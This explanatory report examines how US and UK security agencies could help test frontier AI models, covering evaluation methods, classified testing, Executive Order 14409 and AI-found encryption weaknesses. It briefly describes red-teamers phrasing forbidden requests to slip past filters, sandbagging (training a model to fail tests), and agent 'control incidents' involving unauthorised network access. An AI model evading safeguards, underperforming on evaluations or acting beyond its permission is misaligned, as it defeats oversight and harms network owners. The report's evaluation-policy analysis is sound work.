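# Using national security agencies' technical staff to evaluate AI models

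## Who are the agencies, and what does testing an AI model involve?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Governments test the most advanced models because abilities that make a model useful, such as finding software flaws or explaining laboratory chemistry, can also help a hacker or someone trying to build a weapon. They also want a check on the companies that build the models. When Britain founded a state institute to run these tests, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology observed in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that most evaluations of leading models took place inside the firms that built them, and that no outsider could verify the results.

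People who can test AI models are scarce. A government without AI testers can hire them from AI companies, train its own officials, or use the codebreakers, network defenders and defence scientists who already work for its security agencies. This report uses "security agencies" loosely to cover cyber, signals-intelligence and defence-science bodies. How much a government should rely on the agencies' specialists, and for which parts of the testing, depends on what the agencies are for and what an evaluation requires of the people who run it.

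### The security agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American codebreaking and signals-intelligence agency. It supplies policymakers and military forces with foreign signals intelligence, which is information taken from other countries' communications and electronic signals. It also protects national security systems, the government networks that carry military and classified traffic. The agency is part of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. General Joshua Rudd heads both the NSA and U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. In September, Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that Rudd was reorganising the agency into centres for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence, all of which should be fully working by January 2027. Insiders expected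 the NSA's elite hacking group, Tailored Access Operations, to join the global intelligence centre.

The NSA unit that matters most for AI is the AI Security Center, which General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced in 2023. According to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, its remit included evaluation methodology, best practices and risk frameworks to help national security bodies and defence contractors adopt AI securely. The NSA describes the center's goal as defending the nation's AI, which differs somewhat from measuring what a model could do in an attacker's hands, though the skills overlap. The agency's website lists the center under the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the NSA's office for working with private companies. Matishak reported that it was unclear in September what would happen to that office in the reorganisation.

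The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a civilian body inside the Department of Homeland Security, and its work is defensive. It helps federal agencies protect their networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water. ITPro's *What is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)* compares it to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, though the British centre is part of an intelligence agency and CISA is not.

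That intelligence agency is Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British counterpart of the NSA. Its two legal functions, which are similar to the NSA's, are to monitor and interfere with communications and equipment to gather intelligence, and to advise on cryptography and the protection of information. It answers to the Foreign Secretary. In the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Securing our future*, one Foreign Secretary described being directly responsible for GCHQ under the overall authority of the Prime Minister. A statutory parliamentary committee also oversees the agency's policies, spending, administration and operations, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025).

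The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the public-facing, defensive part of GCHQ. The government formed it in 2016 from parts of GCHQ and MI5, the domestic security service. The NCSC publishes guidance, helps organisations recover from attacks, and leads the national defence against criminal hackers and hostile states. Its staff handle live incidents and work closely with the intelligence agencies, so they know a lot about how intruders behave.

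The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is an executive agency of the Ministry of Defence that does research and has its headquarters at Porton Down in Wiltshire. Its staff are mainly scientists and engineers, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl): Framework Document, March 2025* (2025). According to Dstl's *About us*, the bodies it works for include more than 40 government departments and agencies, and its duties include "sensitive and specialist" science. Porton Down has long been the centre of British research on defence against chemical and biological weapons, and an AI company has little reason to employ anyone with inside knowledge of that subject.

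### The civilian institutes

Both countries also have a civilian institute, a government body outside the security agencies that tests AI models. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and its name has since changed again. On 29 September 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government. The legal definition stayed the same, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. CAISI became CAISSI, and the NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center. The two bodies did most of their work in 2025 and 2026 under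 the older names.

CAISI is the AI industry's main government contact for testing. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks are to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It does this work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. It also assesses foreign models.

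The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before their release. According to its *About* page in 2026, it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. It is not a regulator, and the department stated at the outset that the institute would not designate any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions. People move between the institute and the agencies. Adam Beaumont, its interim director before Henry de Zoete, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported de Zoete's appointment in August.

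### One evaluation from start to finish

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* is the fullest public account of how a state tester investigates questions such as whether a new model would help criminals break into company networks. It dates from 2024, when the institute was about a year old.

Testers first need access to the model. They can use it like any other customer once it is on sale, but findings that arrive before launch can still change the product, so they negotiate with the developer for pre-release access. In the United States, this access rests on voluntary agreements, such as those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* in May 2026. Getting access takes lawyers and trust more than machine-learning skill or knowledge of the threat.

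Test results also depend on which version of the model the developer supplies. Commercial models are trained to decline dangerous requests and have filters that block them. If a tester asks for a working attack and the model declines, the tester learns something about these safeguards but almost nothing about whether the model is able to produce the attack. Nextgov/FCW reported in *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* that, under the May agreements, CAISI would study models with safeguards reduced or removed to see their full capabilities. Developers have their own reasons to agree to this, because safeguards fail. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology judged that determined people could break the safeguards of the time, or exploit poorly secured model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a model. A company that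 wants to know the worst its model could do needs the same tests, and government specialists may know of attacks that its own staff do not.

The testers next choose a risk and trace how it would come about. In the break-in case, they have to decide whether the attacker is a gang with skilled staff or a teenager with none, and which part of the job currently stops such a person. That might be finding a way in, moving from machine to machine unnoticed, or writing a convincing email. The AI Security Institute calls this risk modelling, and cautions that detailed risk models often require highly sensitive information about threat actors and specific paths to harm. Security staff have the most to offer at this step, and machine-learning researchers the least. Done well, risk modelling also produces a capability threshold, an ability that should trigger some action if the model has it.

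Writing the tasks takes both kinds of knowledge. The simplest tasks are sets of questions. For hacking, the institute makes heavy use of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model runs as an agent with software tools and must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Whoever writes such a challenge has to know which weaknesses real attackers use and how to build an environment in which a model can work unattended. The institute found that performance varied greatly from one area of cyber work to another, so one task is never enough. If the concern is inexperienced attackers, the prompts should read as if one wrote them, and the institute suggests taking them from recorded sessions with inexperienced users. Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly, so testers use a harmless proxy and need specialists to confirm that it represents the dangerous ability.

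Agents with tools can do damage during a test. In October 2026 the NSA (2026), CISA, CAISI and others issued ten practices for handling "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant real-world actions that its user didn't intend, such as accessing a network without permission.

Elicitation, the work of getting the model to show its full ability, is mostly a machine-learning job. Testers reword prompts, adjust settings such as the randomness of the output, and give the model extra training on related tasks. They also build scaffolding, software around the model that supplies tools, handles errors and queries it repeatedly. If they do this badly, a dangerous model looks harmless. An expert in network intrusion who has never built a scaffold could easily report that a model is no use to an attacker when the fault was in the test set-up. Even the AI Security Institute conceded that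 it had a long way to go before it could claim results close to the best that a well-motivated actor might get. Testers can also overestimate a model's ability if they tune their methods on the same tasks they later score, so they keep the two sets of tasks separate.

Scoring capture-the-flag tasks is nearly automatic, because the model either finds the flag or does not. For written answers, subject experts draw up a marking scheme and another AI model applies it, once testers have calibrated its marks against those of human experts. Scores are hard to interpret without a human baseline, which should come from novices using an ordinary search engine if the risk concerns novices, and from professionals if it concerns professionals. The baseline can change with how much time people have, whether they may use the internet, and whether they have an incentive to try hard. The most direct method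 is an uplift study, which compares how people do on a task with and without the model's help, but such studies are slow and hard to design. This work depends more on skill in experiments than on skill in hacking, but it also requires expert volunteers, and the agencies employ many people who could take part.

All this measures what the model can do. Testers use red-teaming to judge whether the version on sale will do it for someone who would misuse it. They play the attacker and try to get past the safeguards. This takes some techniques specific to AI models, such as phrasing a forbidden request so that a filter misses it, but it also involves looking for ways around a defence, which many security staff already do in their jobs. Expert red-teaming is thorough but narrow, and the AI Security Institute noted that testers usually try each scenario only once.

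Finally, the testers report their findings. The developer needs to know which specific problems to fix, while officials need a judgement about risk, which again requires knowledge of the threats. If a model that used to solve a third of the tasks now solves half, someone still has to work out which attackers benefit. The institute considered the science too young for evaluations to certify that a model is safe.

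Testers have little time at any stage, particularly before a release. Under the institute's scheme, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting. A worrying result leads to another week or two of manual work, and full expert red-teaming can take several weeks more. Specialists on loan from another agency are useful only if they can start immediately.

### Clearances and classified facilities

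Much of the threat knowledge these steps require is secret by law. To see it, a person needs a security clearance, which is official permission granted after a background investigation that typically covers finances, foreign contacts and any criminal record. Clearances come in levels, and even people with the right level may see only the information they need for their jobs. Security staff already have clearances, but a recruit from an AI company usually has to wait for one, sometimes for months.

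Classified work also has to happen in approved places, with guarded entry, no personal phones, and computers on networks cut off from the internet. Advanced AI models are hard to run there because they normally need large numbers of specialised chips in a commercial data centre, which testers reach over the internet. If testers typed a secret task into that service, they would disclose it to the company. For example, a challenge built around an unpublished software flaw would reveal the flaw. So the developer either allows a copy of the model's weights, probably the company's most valuable property, onto government hardware, or runs the model in a secure enclosure that the government has approved. The same precautions suit a version of the model with its safeguards removed, because neither side wants it stolen.

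NIST describes CAISI's role as leading unclassified evaluations, which leaves open who should run classified ones. In May 2026 Nextgov/FCW reported that the models under CAISI's new agreements would be tested in classified environments, and that the administration was considering an executive order to create government protocols for testing models before they reach the market. On 2 June President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

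## What can security staff test that outsiders cannot?

The case for doing some of this testing inside government predates the June order. When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set up Britain's institute in 2023, it argued that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security", because testers need very sensitive knowledge. But the department was arguing for a civilian institute, and it expected tests of dangerous capabilities to draw on experts inside and outside government. If its argument is right, someone on the test team has to know the secrets, but a security agency doesn't have to run the test. The agency can instead lend a specialist or brief a civilian tester who has a clearance.

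The agencies might still have an advantage because they know about real attackers, hold classified knowledge of weapons and codes, have authority over government networks, and have test tasks that nobody outside has seen. A civilian body could match some of these strengths much more easily than others.

### What attackers can already do

A test score shows what a model can do, but the risk it adds depends on what attackers can do without it. Suppose a model solves half of a set of hacking tasks. Releasing it changes little if criminal gangs can already do the same things with free tools, but it could give thousands of people a rare ability if only three or four governments can do them now. Only someone who knows what the attackers can already do can tell which is the case.

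Security agencies know attackers better than almost anyone else does, which helps them judge who could exploit a weakness. After AI companies found a weakness in some of the encryption now in use, for example, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said on 3 December 2026 that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He thought it would remain "the domain of national security" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). That judgement requires knowing what computers, staff and patience criminal groups have, as well as understanding the mathematics.

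Much of this knowledge is public, though, because the agencies want defenders to use it. In October 2026 the NSA joined the FBI and others in an advisory on hackers linked to the Chinese government, who combine automated tools with hands-on work. Private security firms also investigate break-ins and publish what they find. A civilian tester can use this material to build a fair baseline for ordinary crime and for a good deal of state hacking. The agencies are most likely to withhold techniques whose disclosure would reveal how they were watching, and techniques they use themselves. Those techniques matter most for judging whether a model would raise a moderately capable state's hackers to the level of the best, which few outsiders could assess.

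Even then, the agency does not need to run the test, because an official can tell a cleared tester what a particular group can already do, and the tester can design the tasks accordingly. The agencies' knowledge of attackers probably has gaps too, since they watch foreign states more closely than they watch teenage hackers. It also goes out of date as attackers start using AI.

### Secret knowledge of weapons

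The correct answers to test questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are often secret. A civilian chemist can check a model's answer against published research, but that research has gaps, some of which exist because governments deliberately withhold information. A defence scientist may know that a convincing answer would fail in practice, or that an odd-looking one would work. Testers without that knowledge can raise the alarm over a convincing but useless answer, or mark a dangerous answer wrong.

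The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed secure ways to prompt or fine-tune models with sensitive data among the tools the institute might develop. Fine-tuning means giving a finished model extra training. A hostile state with an old weapons programme could fine-tune a model on its own records. To measure how much that would help the state, a tester needs similar records, which governments do not give to outsiders. The process would also produce a more dangerous model than the original, so testers would have to do the test on classified hardware.

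Classified knowledge of weapons is the best argument that only governments can run certain tests, because a civilian institute without it cannot make up for the gap through care or skill. But no single agency holds all of this knowledge. Dstl holds much of it in Britain, as do the Defense and Energy departments in the United States. Codebreakers have no special insight into nerve agents or pathogens, so putting a signals-intelligence agency in charge of classified testing does not by itself bring in the weapons scientists. And if the worry is a small group with little training, the main question is whether a model helps such people use published science, which testers can study with volunteers and without classified information.

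Reporting the results is also awkward, because telling the developer that a particular answer was correct confirms a secret. The developer may therefore learn only that something in a broad area needs fixing.

### Permission to attack real networks

An agency responsible for government networks can test a model on those networks. Testers usually build imitations instead, such as the simulated company networks that the UK AISI uses, because breaking into a network without its owner's permission is a crime in most countries. An imitation rarely includes everything found in a real network, such as forgotten machines, software that nobody dares to update, staff who reuse passwords, and defenders who may notice an intruder.

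However, the network's owner grants this permission and can grant it to anyone. Companies and government departments already pay contractors to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. A civilian institute could similarly run a model against an ordinary office network with a department's consent. The agencies' advantage is hard to match only on classified networks.

In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA had told him that Mythos, an Anthropic model, had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Some security experts thought the claim overstated. If it is literally true, it is among the most important results from any test of an AI model, and no outsider could have obtained it.

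The claim is hard to interpret. Classified networks normally have no internet connection, so somebody probably installed the model inside or gave it a way in, letting it skip what is often the hardest part of an intrusion. "Broken into" could mean reading files on one unimportant machine or taking control of everything. "Almost all" could refer to every classified system the agency has or to a handful chosen for the test. The significance of the result also depends on whether defenders were watching and free to respond, and whether NSA specialists steered the model when it got stuck.

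The claim also lacks a baseline. The NSA has human red teams, and their record on the same systems would show how much Mythos added. If they usually get into most systems within a fortnight, the model just does it faster and more cheaply. If they usually fail, the result is far more alarming. Warner was also repeating what officials had told him, and a technical finding tends to lose its caveats when a test team's work is relayed to a senator. His statement is fair evidence that the NSA tried Mythos on classified systems and disliked the result, but weak evidence of how the model compares with a skilled human team.

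A test on a real network shows the owner which security holes to close, even when it reveals little about the model in general. But an agency's network has its own mix of old and new equipment, so a model's score there is a poor guide to what it would do to a hospital or a bank. Other testers also cannot repeat the test on the next model to see whether it has improved. An imitation network that stays the same is usually better for comparing models.

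### Test tasks that nobody has seen

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If that text includes a test's tasks and solutions, which researchers call contamination, a model can score well by reproducing the solutions.

Take a public test of 100 hacking tasks, of which 30 have leaked into a model's training data. The model solves all 30 and scores 65% overall. It has therefore solved 35 of the other 70 tasks, which is 50%. An official who had set the danger mark at 60% would raise the alarm over a model whose ability on new problems is well below it. More generally, if a share *c* of the tasks has leaked, the model solves all of those, and its overall score is *s*, then its success rate on the remaining tasks is

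(*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), or here (0.65 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.50.

The leak raises the scores of weak models most. With the same 30 leaked tasks, a model that can solve only 10% of unseen tasks scores 37%, and one that can solve 90% scores 93%. The test therefore shows a gap of 56 points between them instead of 80.

Testers seldom know which tasks have leaked, so they write new ones of similar difficulty and compare the model's scores on the two sets. If the model gets 65% on the public tasks and 50% on the private ones, contamination is a likely cause, provided the private set is large enough. With 100 tasks in each set, a 15-point gap is a little over twice the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 30 private tasks, the same gap is about one and a half times the standard error, and chance could easily explain it.

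Unseen tasks also guard against a developer training its model to refuse or fail the tests, which would make a dangerous model look harmless.

Test tasks can be kept secret without being classified. Exam boards keep upcoming papers secret without an intelligence agency's help, and a civilian institute can protect its tasks by keeping them off the internet, showing them to few people, and having developers agree not to store or train on the prompts. Classifying the tasks adds criminal penalties for leaks, but it also means fewer people can write them and spot mistakes in them. Classification also doesn't hide a task from the company whose service runs the model. Only running a copy of the model on separate hardware does, and this protects unclassified private tasks just as well as classified ones.

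Classifying a task makes sense when its content is secret, as with an unpublished software flaw. Otherwise, private tasks are enough, as long as the institute keeps writing new ones.

### The encryption findings of December 2026

The NSA's special expertise should matter most in codebreaking. Public-key encryption protects bank logins, private messages and most web traffic. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains that this encryption depends on an unproven assumption that certain mathematical operations are easier to do than to undo. A powerful quantum computer could undo most of the operations now in use, so NIST has issued "post-quantum" standards that rest on different mathematics. An AI model good enough at mathematics might find a shortcut for undoing such operations without a quantum computer.

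AI companies were already testing for this ability themselves. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, reports that the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and on a shortened research version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026), the attack on the shortened AES was 200 to 800 times faster, and the researchers spent weeks checking the model's findings.

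The companies had also been talking privately to the government since the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which does not name its sources. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google reportedly told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the NSA, and the Trump administration asked the companies to pause the work. It is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the research and build on it.

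The public learned of this in a confusing order. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Two days later the NSA warned operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. The warning, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), referred to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed about "some cryptographic systems currently in use". At first it was unclear whether the agency meant Anthropic's paper or something else.

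The official messages also seemed to conflict, though they can both be true. In its release, the NSA wrote of "a significant threat" to the encryption that protects sensitive information. In a joint statement on the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA pointed out that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit this year still endangers data that must stay secret for twenty years. Some of the hurry also had nothing to do with AI. Otto (2026) noted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that a rule requiring new national security purchases to use quantum-resistant algorithms was due to start on 1 January.

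Even so, the warning was "quite rare," Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. In guidance issued with the warning, the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use widely. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) pointed out that the agency did not call these methods broken and that none of them had been approved for national security systems. Outsiders still studied the list for clues. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they advised businesses to upgrade quickly.

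On 3 December Whitehouse told reporters that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned different algorithms from those in Anthropic's paper. The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. NIST, which sets the civilian encryption standards, posted a short statement that evening. Soghoian (2026) complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the statement named no algorithms and did not appear to address the private disclosures. The NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, had been the most useful source of technical information. Academic cryptographers stayed largely silent, and Soghoian understood that those who knew the details had promised to keep them secret.

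Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued their own joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly reported them to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, noted that the statement confirmed a *Financial Times* report from two days earlier. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, described it as part of a coordinated effort to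 calm people after a week in which Bitcoin plunged.

### What NSA mathematicians could add

The people who found these weaknesses worked for AI companies and used the companies' own models. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI mention consulting the government about disclosure but do not mention any help with the mathematics. So the companies could discover without the NSA that their models had this ability. Codebreakers have more to offer in working out how much the ability matters.

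Agency staff could help check the results, a task that took weeks in July. Soghoian notes that the NSA claims to be the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States. Its mathematicians also already have clearances. But outsiders can check results too. Anthropic showed its lattice results to a group of outside cryptographers, as well as to the government, before publishing the research. When a finding is too sensitive for academics to see, the agency's clearances may be as much of an advantage as its mathematical skill.

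Outsiders would find it harder to estimate how much computing a real attack would take and who could carry it out. Cryptographers may call a method broken as soon as someone finds an attack that takes less computing than its designers intended, even if the amount is still impractical. To judge whether China could carry out the attack, an analyst needs to know what computers China has and how well its codebreakers use them. The NSA collects intelligence on both, and it has decades of experience with its own codebreaking machines.

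The agency may also know whether a discovery is new. A company can only search the published literature, while the NSA and GCHQ have their own unpublished results and perhaps some idea of what other countries have found. This affects the baseline for judging a model, because one that beats everything in print might have a new ability or might only match what a few intelligence services have known for years. Whitehouse called the discovery new but did not make clear whether the NSA had known of it before the companies did. If it had, it would have had a motive to say nothing. Soghoian raised the possibility that the NSA already knew and said that only people with access to classified information could settle the question.

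Unpublished results could also make good test tasks. If the NSA had found a weakness in a public algorithm and kept it secret, a tester could ask a model to look for weaknesses in that algorithm and several others, and see whether it finds the same one. The answer can't be in the model's training data if it has never left the agency, and the question wouldn't reveal the secret, because anyone might ask it. But if the model found the weakness while running on a company's servers, the company would have the secret too, so the test should run on government hardware.

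VandeHei went further and wrote that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team top models and handle an encryption crisis. The claim is plausible for an encryption crisis, although NIST has cryptographers who could help. Red-teaming is a much larger job. It includes testing a model's knowledge of chemistry and biology and trying to get past its safeguards, and codebreakers have no obvious advantage in either. The companies took their encryption findings to CAISI as well as to the NSA.

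## How does the United States use its security agencies to test models?

In late 2024 a civilian institute led American testing, and the security agencies added classified tests in their areas of expertise. Since June 2026 the director of the NSA has decided which models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. Parts of the earlier arrangement remain in place.

### The October 2024 memorandum

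President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), issued on 24 October 2024, divided model testing among agencies by subject and by secrecy. The Commerce Department's institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, would lead voluntary, unclassified testing before release, on subjects including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models' ability to act on their own. Other agencies would run complementary classified tests.

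Biden gave the NSA's AI Security Center 120 days, until 21 February 2025, to become able to run "rapid systematic classified testing" of models' offensive cyber abilities. The tests had to measure how much a misused model could speed up a hacking operation. The center was to coordinate with the civilian institute and did not have to announce when it was ready.

The Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, got more detailed instructions. It was to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests of models' nuclear and radiological knowledge, using both automated evaluations and human red-teaming. It also had to find a way to move companies' models there legally and securely. Its first evaluations were due within 180 days, and it had to finish them within 30 days of receiving the model. It would also test fine-tuned versions where appropriate.

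Biden moved more slowly on tests involving chemical and biological weapons. Officials had 210 days to write a roadmap for classified tests, and the Energy Department had 270 days to start a pilot project. The roadmap had to include ways to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons development.

Agencies that tested models for safety had to send their results to the civilian institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute, which had arranged the testing, was to be the main contact for telling the developer. Agencies could still test models they were thinking of buying for their own use.

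President Trump rescinded the memorandum, known as NSM-25, on 5 June 2026, three days after signing Executive Order 14409. He had revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025 but left NSM-25 in force.

### TRAINS

The institute began carrying out the memorandum within a month. On 20 November 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), chaired by the institute. The founding members were the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office from the Defense Department; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health from the health department.

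Each member lends specialists, equipment and other resources. Together they develop test methods, assess risks and carry out red-teaming exercises. The institute did not have weapons scientists or codebreakers on the scale of these agencies, so this arrangement let it borrow theirs while keeping control of the tests.

TRAINS continued after the change of president and after the institute became CAISI. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, though NIST did not name the new ones in its update. It is hard to tell how much the group has grown, because one can count the founders as four departments or as a larger number of agencies inside them. The number of agencies is also a poor guide to how many people each one sends, or for how long.

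When CAISI announced its new testing agreements that month, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements allowed testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies could take part through TRAINS. The formal arrangements therefore already allowed a civilian body to have NSA specialists test a company's unreleased model in a classified setting.

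### The dispute of May 2026

Some national security officials, alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos model, wanted the intelligence agencies to have a bigger role and to evaluate such models before release. Anthropic had held Mythos back from general release because of its skill at hacking. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, Mythos had found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies.

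Commerce officials objected that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if spy agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon. The *Washington Post* report *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku), which is based on anonymous sources, described a sharply split administration and quoted one person calling the dispute a "knife fight".

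NIST announced CAISI's new agreements on 5 May and took the web page down three days later. The Next Web reported that CAISI staff were told to remove the page but not why. The *Post*'s sources attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House.

Outside the administration, even supporters of the intelligence agencies wanted to divide the work. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who said the government's "real computational brains" are at the NSA but wanted Commerce to have a role too. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, agreed that the government should draw on the intelligence agencies' expertise, but he thought they should not have sole responsibility for assessing models and pointed out that the NSA does not specialise in biological or chemical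 weapons.

Himes's argument supports giving the NSA early access, but the NSA could have had that through TRAINS without running the programme. Commerce's prediction about the companies has not obviously come true. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept talking privately to both the NSA and CAISI over the summer about their progress on encryption. But companies may cooperate because they fear the consequences of refusing, so their conduct is weak evidence that they trust the NSA.

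Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but called it off hours before the ceremony. The draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate and required developers of the most powerful systems to submit reports, according to The Next Web. It also proposed 90 days of government access before release. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of it and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

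### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The order that Trump signed on 2 June does not mention CAISI. Section 3, which deals with testing, covers only hacking ability. It omits biological, chemical and nuclear risks, which Biden had assigned to particular departments.

Trump's order gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber abilities. They were the Treasury Secretary, the director of the NSA acting for the Secretary of War, and the director of CISA acting for the Secretary of Homeland Security. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the director of NIST. The order did not specify which of the three agencies would write the tasks or run the tests, and it provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service's guide for lawmakers, *Controlling Advanced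 Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noted that the resources and proper roles for such technical work remained unclear.

The director of the NSA decides whether a model passes the threshold to become a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and officials in the Department of War. Commerce and NIST are listed for designing the process but not for these decisions, so the country's most experienced civilian testers have no guaranteed say in whether a particular model qualifies.

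The phrase "such a determination" leaves some doubt about whether the NSA director decides where the threshold lies or which models cross it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) takes it to mean which models cross it. Senator Budd, in a letter prompted by reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, described setting the threshold as a task for all three agencies. On either reading, the NSA director must consult the others but does not need their agreement.

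Developers can ask the government whether a model counts as covered while they are still developing it. Asking is voluntary, but developers can't refuse the label. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that the NSA makes the decision using a secret benchmark that developers can't contest, in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and section 3 provides no way to appeal.

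Koopman is right about the text, but the NSA needs access to a model to test it. If a developer doesn't share its model before launch, the model might not receive the label until customers are already using it. The label carries no penalty under section 3 and mainly allows the next steps to begin. A company might still reasonably worry about how customers or other parts of the government would treat a model that the NSA had singled out.

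The developer may then let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", who may get it well before the public does. For example, if a company planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 March 2027 and release it publicly in April, government testers could start on 30 January. The framework must include protections for the company's secrets and rules against leaks by government insiders. The Congressional Research Service warned that storing sensitive model details on federal systems could attract attackers.

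Thirty days is short for a thorough evaluation. On the UK AISI's timetable, automated tests and the manual work that follows a worrying result could use up nearly all of that time before expert red-teaming started. The 90 days in the earlier draft would have left time for the red-teaming. David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense. The shorter period helps the companies and may well have made them more willing to take part, but it also limits how much testing can be done.

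Under the order, the developer and the government together select trusted partners, organisations that get the model early so that they can find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic had already given a preview of Mythos to about 150 organisations involved in cyber defence on its own initiative.

The last clause of section 3 prevents anyone from using the section to create compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The clause applies only to "this section", so it does not remove any power the government already has under other laws, such as the power to control exports.

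### What NSPM-11 added

On 5 June Trump issued a second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum. It mainly concerns the military's and intelligence agencies' own use of AI and orders them to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay".

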